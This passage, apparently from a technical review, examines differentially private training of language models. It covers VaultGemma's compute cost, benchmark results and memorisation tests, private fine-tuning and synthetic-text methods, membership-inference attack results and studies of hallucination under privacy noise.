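| Noise-batch ratio | 0.614 / 517,989 | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tokens processed | 517,989 × 100,000 × 1,024 | about 53 trillion |
| Passes over the dataset | 53 trillion / 13 trillion | about 4 |
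| Tokens per parameter | 53 trillion / 1 billion | about 53,000 |
| Compute | 6 × 1 billion × 53 trillion | about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs |

A noise-batch ratio of about one in a million matters because the noise is added to a billion parameters at once. The noise has a total length of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × √10⁹, or 0.04, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. That average is usually much shorter than 1, because the gradients from different texts point in different directions and largely cancel out.

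Google used 2,048 of its TPU chips. Each processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before every update, so a batch could hold 524,288 sequences. Google had started with simpler, uniform batches, but for the real run it switched to Poisson sampling, which makes the number of sequences vary from batch to batch. It fixed the batch size slightly above the average and filled the empty places with padding, which took up less than 2% of the batch.

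Google also shortened the training sequences to make such large batches feasible. As a result, VaultGemma can take in only 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, including any instructions. It can't summarise a long report or hold an extended conversation, and short benchmark questions don't test for this limitation.

### The compute price

By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 3 × 10²³ FLOPs would be enough to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without differential privacy. The same rule gives 20 billion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model, and VaultGemma processed more than 2,600 times as many. This second comparison somewhat overstates the extra compute that privacy requires. McKenna and colleagues note that developers often train small models for longer than the rule suggests, because small models take less compute to run after training.

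These estimates are probably a bit low because they leave out the extra work of clipping each example's gradient and adding noise. McKenna and colleagues argue that this work adds little when the software is efficient and the run is spread over many chips, but also say that large multi-machine runs need more careful study.

VaultGemma would probably have been better if Google had used more compute. McKenna and colleagues give a rough formula, N·√(ε/T), for the batch size at which further increases start to help less. With about 13 billion sequences (N), ε = 2 and 100,000 steps (T), it comes to 57 million, about a hundred times the batch size Google used. A larger batch would therefore still have reduced the noise-batch ratio almost in proportion, so compute seems to have limited the run more than the privacy budget did.

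If a model with ten billion parameters also needed 53,000 tokens per parameter, it would have to process 530 trillion tokens, about 40 passes over the same dataset, and would use 100 times VaultGemma's compute. No developer appears to have published a privately pretrained language model larger than VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 talk mainly about private fine-tuning, still offered VaultGemma as proof that DP works at production scale.

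### Benchmark scores

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The table adds a guessing score, which a model could get without understanding the questions, and the share of Gemma 3's advantage over that score that VaultGemma keeps. For BoolQ, whose answers are mostly "yes", the guessing score is what a model would get by always answering "yes".

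| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Advantage kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 11% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 58% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 39% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 66% |
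| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | none given | 80% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 62 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 0% |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 28% |

The raw gaps are misleading in places. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 by only seven points on BoolQ, for example, but it does no better than a program that always answers "yes". On hard science questions it is barely above guessing. The test format may be partly to blame there: Google's model card lists ARC-Challenge with 25 worked examples in the prompt, which leaves about 40 tokens for each in a model that can read only 1,024. (The card also gives HellaSwag as a test with ten worked examples, while the technical report says none.)

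If the long-tail theory is right, private training should damage factual recall more than general language skill. The TriviaQA result fits this, since VaultGemma keeps only 28% of Gemma 3's advantage on TriviaQA but 66% on PIQA. However, VaultGemma also does badly on HellaSwag, which needs little rare knowledge. Compared with GPT-2, it is better at trivia and worse at HellaSwag, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. A model that is weaker for any reason will also miss rare facts, so these scores can't separate the effects of rarity from general undertraining.

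### How much of the gap comes from privacy?

Google calls Gemma 3 1B VaultGemma's "non-private counterpart", but VaultGemma also uses an older architecture and training recipe, and the data mixture of the Gemma 2 series. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports more factual errors in VaultGemma's writing than in that of the ordinary Gemma models. It names Gemma 2 2B as the model with matching data, but that model is twice as large as VaultGemma, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of privacy either.

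Google also trained the Gemma 3 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one. A private model cannot safely learn from a larger model trained on the same data without differential privacy, because the larger model's predictions would carry information about that data that the privacy guarantee does not cover. Whether to count the loss of this method as an effect of privacy is a matter of judgement. Distillation makes Gemma 3 a poor baseline for the effect of noise alone, but losing it is a real disadvantage for anyone who needs a fully private model.

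A matched comparison would need a second VaultGemma, trained without clipping or noise and with settings tuned for ordinary training. Google has not published one. The gaps of 22 points on HellaSwag and 29 points on TriviaQA are therefore between VaultGemma and a good ordinary model of the same size, and they are probably larger than the effect of noise and clipping alone at that size. At equal compute, the ordinary model would be many times larger than VaultGemma, and the gap would almost certainly be wider.

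Fine-tuning removes some of VaultGemma's disadvantage. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for VaultGemma and Llama 3.2 1B after ordinary, non-private fine-tuning. VaultGemma sorted news articles by topic with 90.7% accuracy, and Llama with 90.1%. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, VaultGemma scored 59.9% and Llama 79.5%. The comparison isn't matched, because Llama comes from a different company and was trained on different data, but a 20-point difference after fine-tuning on the same task suggests that a little fine-tuning does not eliminate the weakness.

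### Is private training five years behind?

*VaultGemma*'s technical report describes the model's performance as comparable to that of models trained without differential privacy "from roughly five years ago", based on GPT-2's scores. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and VaultGemma in 2025, so six years would be closer. GPT-2 also scores higher on three of the six tests run on both models (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and PIQA). VaultGemma is clearly ahead only on TriviaQA, and the differences on ARC-Easy and BoolQ are under one point.

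Averaged over the six tests, GPT-2 scores 46.2 and VaultGemma 43.1. Most of that difference comes from ARC-Challenge, where GPT-2's reported 39.8 is suspiciously high, since it is above even Gemma 3's score. Without that test, GPT-2 averages 47.5 and VaultGemma 46.4. "About as good as GPT-2" is therefore a fair description of VaultGemma, which has a third fewer parameters.

The number of years, though, is a poor measure of how much harder privacy makes it to train a capable model. VaultGemma used a modern dataset and drew on six more years of research on how to train language models, and it still had to process 53 trillion tokens to reach GPT-2's level. The figure also doesn't imply that private models will reach today's standard in five or six years. That depends on how much compute developers are willing to use and on whether new training methods still work under noise. The results for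 Muon suggest that some of them will help less with noise than without it.

### What the model memorised

VaultGemma should reveal very little about any one training sequence. To test this, Google sampled about a million passages uniformly from the model's training sources, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even when Google allowed a 10% difference. All the ordinary Gemma models had detectable rates of memorisation. Zero matches in a million independent samples means that VaultGemma's true average rate is very probably below three in a million.

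In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, reached a very different figure by choosing their passages. They used a benchmark drawn from the Pile, a public collection of text, in which every 100-token passage occurs at least five times and the opening has only one possible continuation. They also excluded trivially repetitive passages, which left 14,460. The share that each model completed was:

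| Model | Exact, one attempt | Within 10%, one attempt | Exact, best of five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not tested |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 passages exactly, only 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. Some of that reduction may be because VaultGemma is a smaller and weaker model, which would memorise less even without DP.

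Google has not confirmed that these passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and a capable model can sometimes complete a text it has never seen. But that can't explain one case, in which the model received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a code of 40 random-looking characters that identifies a computer file, and correctly produced the second half. If the second half is 20 characters with 16 possibilities each, the chance of guessing it is less than one in 10²⁴. The hash was almost certainly in the training data, probably many times.

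Both results can be true mainly because repetition weakens VaultGemma's guarantee. Google said when it announced the model that it essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Uniform sampling mostly picks text that occurs once or a few times, which DP protects well, whereas Diwan and colleagues looked only at repeated text.

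The two figures are consistent only if passages like those in the benchmark are very rare in Google's data. If VaultGemma reproduces 7.6% of such passages but fewer than three in a million of all passages, benchmark-like passages can make up at most about one in 25,000. That is plausible, because Google filtered its data to reduce recitation, and the benchmark selects for text that models can reproduce. It also means that five copies of a passage are probably not enough for VaultGemma to recite it. The passages it does recite may well have dozens or hundreds of copies across the web.

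Memorising much of this text, such as software licences and file hashes, harms nobody, but memorising contact details can. Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts, such as "You can call" followed by a common first name, and twice it produced details that they could match to a real person. One was an employee of a London council whose details were on public websites. The two matches could be partly luck, and without access to the training data nobody can tell whether the model had memorised the details. But sequence-level DP gives the least protection to personal data repeated across many sequences, such as a phone number in the footer of every page on an organisation's website. To protect such data, a developer has to remove the duplicates before training or choose a privacy unit that covers all of them together.

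## Fine-tuning and synthetic text: how much of a private dataset's value survives

Few developers will pay for a pretraining run with differential privacy (DP) like VaultGemma's. If they pretrain on public data and use DP only for fine-tuning, the model just has to learn from the private data what the public data lacked.

In 2021, Li, Tramèr and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, and Yu, Naik and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, privately fine-tuned models that scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard language tests. In one of these tests, MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Yu and colleagues scored 87.8% on it at ε = 6.7 with RoBERTa-large, a model that Facebook released in 2019, compared with 90.2% for the same model without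 privacy.

### Why fine-tuning tolerates noise

A model pretrained on billions of words already has most of what it needs to sort sentence pairs into three classes. Fine-tuning makes only a small adjustment, and the gradients from different examples largely point in the same direction, so they add up across a batch while the noise added for privacy stays the same size. Li and colleagues also found that much of the earlier performance loss came from reusing settings from non-private training, including small batches.

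Yu and colleagues also trained fewer parameters. One of their methods was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank-8 correction, LoRA trains 16,000 parameters instead of a million. Training 1,000 times fewer parameters reduces the total length of the noise by a factor of about 32.

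Training fewer parameters does not always help, though. Li and colleagues got good results training all of them. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) compared four fine-tuning methods on GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL. Full fine-tuning and LoRA held up best under noise. Prefix-tuning, which trains only some artificial inputs to each layer, did worst, and worse in the larger model than in the smaller one. Du and colleagues suspect that noise does more damage when the model's whole adaptation depends on a few parameters.

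A newer idea is to add noise only in the directions that matter for the task. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, do it like this:

1. Fine-tune the model for one pass over the data, saving copies of its parameters along the way.
2. Find the 32 or 64 directions in which the parameters moved most. These directions form the "subspace".
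3. Fine-tune again, but reduce each example's gradient to its components along those directions before clipping it and adding noise.
4. Convert the noisy result back into an update of all the parameters.

The noise then affects 32 numbers instead of 125 million. These are their accuracy figures for RoBERTa-base at ε = 4. The task in SST-2 and IMDB is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and in QNLI it is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

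| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | QNLI | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning, no privacy | 95.1% | 94.2% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Full fine-tuning with DP | 75.9% | 78.9% | 60.0% | 33.5% |
| LoRA with DP | 88.8% | 88.9% | 80.5% | 43.3% |
| Subspace with DP | 93.2% | 93.5% | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| Subspace with DP, also used to find the subspace | 78.9% | 86.0% | 65.7% | 35.8% |

Privacy appears to reduce accuracy very little in the fourth row, but the fifth row is the relevant one if the subspace has to come from the private data. There, Zheng and colleagues used three quarters of the privacy budget to find the subspace, and accuracy on MNLI fell almost to the 33% that guessing would give. They recommend taking the subspace from a public dataset instead. The model scored 90.1% on SST-2 with a subspace from IMDB, and 90.9% on IMDB with a subspace from SST-2. That is only one or two points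 better than the best existing method in their comparison, and real private data will rarely have such a close public match, since both datasets are film reviews with the same two labels. The fourth row's scores are higher than either alternative gave, but they probably rest on a subspace that the team extracted from the task's own data without noise, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover everything the model learned from that data.

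The baselines are also weak. Every method in the table used batches of 32, which is far too small for private training. LoRA with DP scored 43.3% on MNLI here, while Yu and colleagues got 83.5% from RoBERTa-base five years earlier. They used an ε of 6.7 rather than 4, but that can't plausibly explain a 40-point gap. Compared with a well-tuned private baseline, the subspace method's lead on MNLI would be about three points instead of 43.

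### The public-pretraining objection

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini made the main objection to this line of work in a 2024 position paper, *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*. They argue that a model pretrained on the web may already be able to do the tasks used to test private fine-tuning. Judging film reviews, for example, is a generic skill, so a good score after private fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model could learn something that exists only in a hospital's files. Sensitive data may also be poorly represented on the web.

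They also object to calling the result private when the pretraining data stays unprotected. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining text Pythia 1B, an open model with a public training set, could still reproduce after private fine-tuning. With most kinds of private fine-tuning, it could reproduce more than 460 of the passages tested. Prefix-tuning at ε = 0.1 reduced the number to about 430.

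### How the baseline decides the answer

In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) ran one of the few comparisons that include the untuned model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 15,000 clinical notes and measured its perplexity on notes it had not seen. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. The last column gives the share of the improvement that each private model kept, measured in log perplexity.

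| Model | Perplexity | Share of improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 52.3 | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.9 | 100% |
| DP, ε = 6.37 | 26.7 | 45% |
| DP, ε = 2.84 | 28.4 | 41% |
| DP, ε = 0.79 | 30.5 | 36% |
| DP, ε = 0.22 | 33.2 | 31% |

Comparison with the first row shows that the private models learned a fair amount, even at an extremely strict ε of 0.22, although privacy more than doubles perplexity. They presumably learned what thousands of notes share, such as vocabulary and layout. Jawad and colleagues used batches of four, which makes the noise-batch ratio about one in ten at ε = 6.37, so better settings would probably preserve more of the improvement.

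In another experiment, most of the damage had little to do with privacy. The same team fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on synthetic clinical notes and then gave it four medical and biological tests:

| Test | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with DP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 42.2% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Clinical knowledge | 57.4% | 26.8% | 21.5% |
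| College biology | 61.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 65.8% | 55.8% | 46.2% |

Across the four tests, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 86% of the lost points, and DP for the rest. On three of the tests, both fine-tuned models score at about chance level, so those tests could hardly have detected further harm from DP. On the fourth, PubMedQA, DP doubled the loss. Jawad and colleagues call this DP run preliminary. It used ε = 100 and a very loose clipping limit, so it provides little evidence of how much a meaningful privacy guarantee would lower scores.

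A weak baseline can also make privacy look beneficial. *LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026) fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, on 300 invented patient records, then measured perplexity on 50 general sentences with no clinical content. Perplexity was 180 for the ordinary model and about 120 for the private ones, which the paper describes as a 47% to 50% improvement in utility.

| Model | Training error after ten passes | Perplexity on general text |
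| --- | --- | --- |
| No privacy | 0.15 | 179.9 |
| ε = 8 | 1.04 | 119.6 |
| ε = 2 | 2.79 | 121.3 |
| ε = 0.5 | 6.08 | 122.0 |

The ordinary model nearly memorised 300 repetitive sentences and lost some of its general ability in the process. The model at ε = 0.5 learned very little about patient records but still got a high utility score, because a model scores well on the test if fine-tuning barely changes it. Mivule gives no score for the untuned DistilGPT-2, which might well have scored higher than all the fine-tuned models. A fairer baseline would have been the ordinary model after a single pass, when its training error was 1.00, about the same as the ε = 8 model's after ten. Stopping there might have avoided the loss of general ability without adding any noise.

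A developer cannot rely on noise to preserve general ability, which in one experiment depended far more on which parameters were trained. In *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B on customer-service conversations. Its accuracy on a science test fell by about 75 points with ordinary full fine-tuning, 70 with DP-SGD and only 5 with LoRA and no noise.

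### Synthetic text as a substitute for the data

A developer can use a privately trained model to write a new dataset instead of releasing the model itself. The usual method is to fine-tune a generator on the private text with DP-SGD and then sample as many documents from it as needed. Sampling causes no further privacy loss, and colleagues can read the documents, label them and train any number of models on them. Developers can make synthetic preference data in a similar way.

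*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of synthetic text can't show whether it carries anything new. (Kamath, who co-wrote the 2024 objection, also co-wrote this paper.) Many studies train a classifier on synthetic film reviews and test it on real ones, although modern models can classify film reviews without any such training. Others measure how closely the synthetic text resembles the original, which rewards matching its style. Many also use a large model to generate training text for a much smaller one, which may improve simply because it is imitating a better model.

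Their benchmark removes all three problems. The private corpus contains facts that the base model could not have met, the test asks short factual questions, and the generator and the learner start from the same base model. There are two corpora, each with about 200,000 training documents in the version they tested:

- **Geminon** describes invented creatures in the style of Pokémon. A program makes up each creature's type, size, abilities and fighting statistics, and the corpus spreads these facts over several kinds of article. One question asks for the classification of Boreling, which is "Frost Geminon".
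- **News** consists of articles from after the base model's training cutoff. One question asks who refereed the India–Pakistan match in cricket's Asia Cup on 14 September 2025. The answer is Andy Pycroft, and at least 648 articles support it.

Since DP is meant to suppress one-off facts, the main questions concern facts with many independent sources. Each Geminon fact appears in about 200 records. For News, Liu and colleagues kept the 560 questions with at least 200 supporting articles. They counted an article as support only if adding it to a model's prompt made the model start answering correctly, and they checked only articles that a search had retrieved, so the true number of supporting articles is probably higher. They plan to release new corpora every quarter, before newer models can learn from the old ones.

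The base models were Gemma 3 1B and 4B. The figures are the percentage of questions that the learner answered correctly:

| What the learner trained on | Geminon, 1B | Geminon, 4B | News, 1B | News, 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| The real corpus | 88.2 | 96.4 | 51.3 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic text, no privacy | 86.3 | 92.5 | 53.0 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 100 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 25.9 |
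| Synthetic text, ε = 10 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 |

(These come from the paper's full results. Its main text gives different figures for some private runs, such as 13.7% for the 4B model on Geminon at ε = 100, but the conclusion is the same.)

For the 4B models, synthetic text generated without differential privacy preserves 96% of what the learner gains from the real Geminon corpus and 91% of the gain from News. At ε = 100 those shares fall to 3% and 21%, and at ε = 10 to 2% and 10%. An ε of 100 already offers no meaningful worst-case protection, so a developer can't recover the lost gains by accepting a somewhat weaker guarantee.

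On Geminon, synthetic text generated with privacy still resembled the real corpus, though it had lost nearly all of the facts. Liu and colleagues measured resemblance with MAUVE, which gave two halves of the real corpus a score of 0.87 when compared with each other. Synthetic text from the 4B generator scored 0.83 without privacy and 0.73 at ε = 10, so a team that checked only this score would conclude that the private dataset was slightly worse than the non-private one. On News, resemblance fell further, from 0.74 to 0.43.

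### Why the facts disappear

The obstacle to these answers is DP-SGD, at least as Liu and colleagues ran it, rather than differential privacy itself. By the group-privacy formula, a guarantee of ε = 10 sets no useful limit on what a model may learn from even two records, and here there were 200.

They also tested whether the facts were lost in sampling by fine-tuning the learner with DP directly on the real corpus. It did only slightly better than the learner trained on private synthetic text, so the generator had never learned most of the facts, despite repeated exposure. Private training ran through the corpus up to eight times, so each Geminon fact came up as many as 1,500 times, compared with about 320 in ordinary training.

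Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping is the cause. Names and numbers are hard for the model to predict, so they produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks most. They did not test this explanation, and dilution may matter as much. All 200,000 articles help the model learn the style of the corpus, but only one in a thousand helps it learn a particular creature's weight. On average, only about one article with that fact appears in every two batches of 512, while the noise is the same size for both kinds of learning.

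If dilution is the cause, larger batches should help. Liu and colleagues used batches of at most 512, which is 16 times the size in their ordinary runs and took about five times the compute. By McKenna and colleagues' rough formula, larger batches should keep helping up to about 11,500 for this dataset at ε = 10. A developer with 20 times more compute could probably reduce the noise a good deal. The benchmark shows that current methods fail at a normal research budget, but not how much of the loss a large company could recover with more compute.

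More sources per fact also help. On News, training on private synthetic text began to beat no training at around 600 supporting articles. This is the best available estimate of how many records DP-SGD needs before a model starts to learn a new fact, but it applies to one dataset of this size and will change with the batch size and ε.

The 4B learner picked up few of the Geminon facts that appear only once, even without privacy, so there was little for privacy to remove. It answered 5.0% of questions about these facts after training on the real corpus, 2.1% after non-private synthetic text, and 0.8% after private synthetic text at either privacy budget. Feldman's theory concerns the value of memorising one-off examples, but a model that goes through its data once or twice hardly memorises them.

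Methods that never train on the private text do no better. In Private Evolution, a public model generates documents, each private record counts as a vote for the documents most similar to it, and the developer adds noise to the vote counts. The model then generates variations of the documents with the most votes, and the process repeats. After ten rounds at ε = 10, the 1B learner scored 0.2% on Geminon and 9.2% on News, slightly below the untrained model on both. The votes can only select from what the model generates, and the model will not generate Boreling's weight by chance.

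In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use noisy similarity scores as a reward for training the generator. They report that this closes the gap between Private Evolution and DP fine-tuning without feeding private documents to the generator. But they judged the text by how well BERT-small and GPT-2 predicted the next word after training on it, while the generator was a much stronger model with three billion parameters. Liu and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch. A single noisy score for a whole document contains very little information about any name or number in it, so the method is unlikely to do well on new facts.

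ContinuousBench is a harsh test for some purposes. A company that wants a model to sort support tickets or write in its house style needs patterns that thousands of records share, and the private GPT-2 models kept a good part of those. Liu and colleagues accept that resemblance scores may be a better guide for such tasks. But a hospital that wants its notes to teach a model about a new drug's side effects needs something much closer to Geminon, and the promising scores of 2021 don't indicate whether that would work.

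### What the privacy buys

Attack tests measure how much privacy developers gain from private training. The usual metric is AUC, the probability that an attacker gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than one chosen at random from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Test | Attacker's point of comparison | No privacy | With DP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
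| Du and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | A model trained on the target's own output | 0.98 | about 0.58 |
| Jawad and colleagues, GPT-2 | The public base model | 0.82 | 0.51 (ε = 6.37) |
| Marek and colleagues, Pythia 1B | The public base model | 0.97 | 0.55 (ε = 8) |
| Marek and colleagues, Pythia 1B | A near-copy of the target | 1.00 | 0.78 (ε = 8) |

(The Du figures are for full fine-tuning, and the Marek figures are averages over four fine-tuning methods and four datasets that resemble the pretraining data.)

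Ordinary fine-tuning leaks a lot of information about its training data, and even a loose privacy budget stops most attacks. Du and colleagues found that reducing ε further made little difference to the attack AUC. Mivule's attack was still right about 60% of the time under differential privacy, but guessing that every record was in the training data would have done as well, because 300 of his 500 test records were.

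The worrying result is in the last row of the table, where the attacker trains a second model the same way as the target, on a different part of the same private dataset. Few outsiders could do this, but a former employee or partner organisation might. Marek and colleagues also found more leakage when the private data resembled the pretraining data, whether or not the same documents appeared in both. At ε = 8, the near-copy attack averaged 0.78 on similar data and 0.73 on dissimilar data.

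Those near-copy figures need some caution. At ε = 0.1, no attack can have a true AUC above about 0.525, however much the attacker knows, yet Marek and colleagues report averages of 0.61 and 0.64, and 0.80 in one case. With full fine-tuning, the attack did slightly better at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 8 on three of the four similar datasets, although the extra noise should have weakened it. The training software may not have delivered the stated guarantee, or the training and outside records may have differed in some way that the attack detected. Until somebody explains these results, they are weak support for the paper's advice to use an ε below 0.1.

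Researchers also disagree about whether LoRA could replace the noise. Das and colleagues conclude that LoRA alone protects privacy about as well as DP-SGD, with roughly half the computation. They measured privacy by how badly a model predicts the sensitive words in its training data, such as names and order numbers. Du and colleagues instead attacked LoRA without noise directly and got an AUC above 0.8, and Marek and colleagues got between 0.86 and 1.00 with the near-copy attack. A model can predict order numbers poorly on average and still reveal that a particular conversation was in its training data. LoRA without noise also has no privacy guarantee, so a better attack could defeat whatever protection it gives.

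Du and colleagues also tested whether a secret could be extracted, by adding the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" to a set of Wikipedia text until it made up 0.25% of the training examples, or about 90 copies. After ordinary full fine-tuning, the model could complete the code. With DP, the risk of extraction fell sharply even at ε = 50, where the formal guarantee provides no useful protection for a secret with 90 copies. The same effect erased the Geminon facts, because DP-SGD cannot distinguish a secret with 90 copies from a useful fact with 200 sources.

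## Experiments on factual accuracy and confidence

A model that has not learned a fact can leave it out or make up something false. Scores on short questions, like those in ContinuousBench, don't distinguish between the two. Ramesh and colleagues ran the first study of whether private training makes language models hallucinate more, defined here as making claims that the training data doesn't support.

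### Writing about new topics

They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, whose public training data ends in 2020, on 124 Wikipedia articles about AI and 231 about science that were missing from that data. They mixed in 20,000 other articles to make the dataset large enough for private training. Some of the AI articles overlap (three concern DeepSeek, for example), so the private models had a little repetition to learn from.

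The team then gave each model a title and had it write the article. Llama 3.1 8B split the article into single claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. FactScore is the percentage of these claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base GPT-J | 32.9 (28.4–37.5) | 52.1 (48.9–55.0) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, without the new articles | 30.3 (26.3–34.4) | 52.6 (49.0–56.1) |
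| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 (33.2–42.0) | 56.1 (52.6–59.5) |
| DP, ε = 16 | 33.8 (29.2–38.2) | 53.6 (50.1–57.1) |
| DP, ε = 8 | 31.6 (27.3–35.7) | 53.5 (50.1–57.1) |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for averages taken topic by topic, which differ from the scores shown by at most 0.2 points.)

On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning gained 4.8 points over the base model. Private fine-tuning gained 0.9 points at ε = 16 and scored slightly below the base model at ε = 8, though that last difference could be due to chance. On science topics, ordinary fine-tuning gained four points, and the private models gained a bit more than a third of that.

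The large overlap between the intervals is a poor guide to whether the models differ, because all the models wrote about the same topics and some topics are hard for every model. Tests comparing scores on AI topics with those from ordinary fine-tuning gave p = 0.00002 at ε = 8 and p = 0.009 at ε = 16 when each article counted as a separate observation. Those figures overstate the evidence, because the team generated about four articles per topic and articles on the same topic tend to share errors. A stricter test, which compared each model's worst article on each topic, gave p = 0.007 at ε = 8 and p = 0.079 at ε = 16, so the effect of the looser budget on AI topics is uncertain. Both differences on science topics were significant in both tests.

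Human raters found a larger gap. Five computer science students checked claims about 30 AI topics. The ordinary model and the ε = 16 model had both received FactScores of at least 50% on 15 of these topics and below 50% on the other 15.

| | Ordinary | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-scoring articles: claims true | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Higher-scoring articles: claims supported by the source | 0.54 | 0.32 |
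| Lower-scoring articles: claims true | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Lower-scoring articles: claims supported by the source | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The automatic score may understate the difference, since it had put both models in the same half on every topic. But 30 topics is a small sample, and the students agreed with each other much more than with the automatic judge. The science gap between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 8 also shrank from 2.6 points to 1.7 when a small DeepSeek model was the judge, and it disappeared when the team sampled the articles with more randomness.

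### More false claims or fewer true ones?

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private models do not just omit what they failed to learn but "actively generate incorrect content instead". Their own counts suggest a milder reading. They grouped claims that meant the same thing and counted the groups:

| | AI: supported | AI: unsupported | Science: supported | Science: unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
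| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1,198 | 1,992 | 2,896 | 2,417 |
| ε = 16 | 1,103 | 2,002 | 2,467 | 2,128 |
| ε = 8 | 1,019 | 2,011 | 2,378 | 2,222 |

The number of distinct unsupported claims hardly changed on AI topics and fell on science topics. The share of false claims rose because the articles made fewer true ones. Readers are still worse off, because a smaller part of each of the privately trained model's articles was true, though the articles were nearly as long (80 words at ε = 8 against 87, on AI topics). But these results look like those of a model that lacks some knowledge and writes anyway, as the base model does.

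Ignorance of the topic can also explain the falsehoods that a model repeats. AlphaEvolve is an AI system from Google DeepMind for designing algorithms. Given its name as a title, the ordinary model wrote that it generates molecular structures, while the private models repeatedly described a video game with enemies and an invented studio. Ramesh and colleagues take such repetition as a sign that DP systematically shifts a model towards false content. At ε = 8, the private models repeated 0.34 true claims for every false one on AI topics and 0.88 on science topics. But the ordinary model that had never seen the new articles had almost identical ratios, 0.35 and 0.89, so the pattern does not require any special effect of noise.

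Another run points the same way. When the team left the AI and science articles out of fine-tuning, the private models scored about four or five points higher than the ordinary one on those topics. This is weak evidence, because two of the reported science averages are higher than their quartiles allow. Still, the result raises a question about the main comparison, because the ordinary model trained for 15 passes in batches of 8 and the private ones for 20 passes in batches of 4,096. These differences in tuning may have moved the scores in either direction.

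Private fine-tuning did not measurably reduce GPT-J's accuracy on its original training data. On 250 Wikipedia articles from that data, the base model scored 29.7%, the ordinary fine-tuned model 30.4%, and the private models 29.5% at ε = 16 and 30.6% at ε = 8. Private fine-tuning therefore risks false statements mainly about the material added in fine-tuning, which is probably what users will ask about.

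Ramesh and colleagues tried a published method that adds less noise to the parameters that seem most important, but it scored about the same as DP-SGD. They also found a gap in the method's privacy proof. The method uses the private gradients to choose which parameters get less noise, and the proof does not account for what that choice reveals.

### VaultGemma's articles

In pretraining, the gaps are wider. Ramesh and colleagues gave the same titles to VaultGemma and several ordinary models:

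| Topics | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
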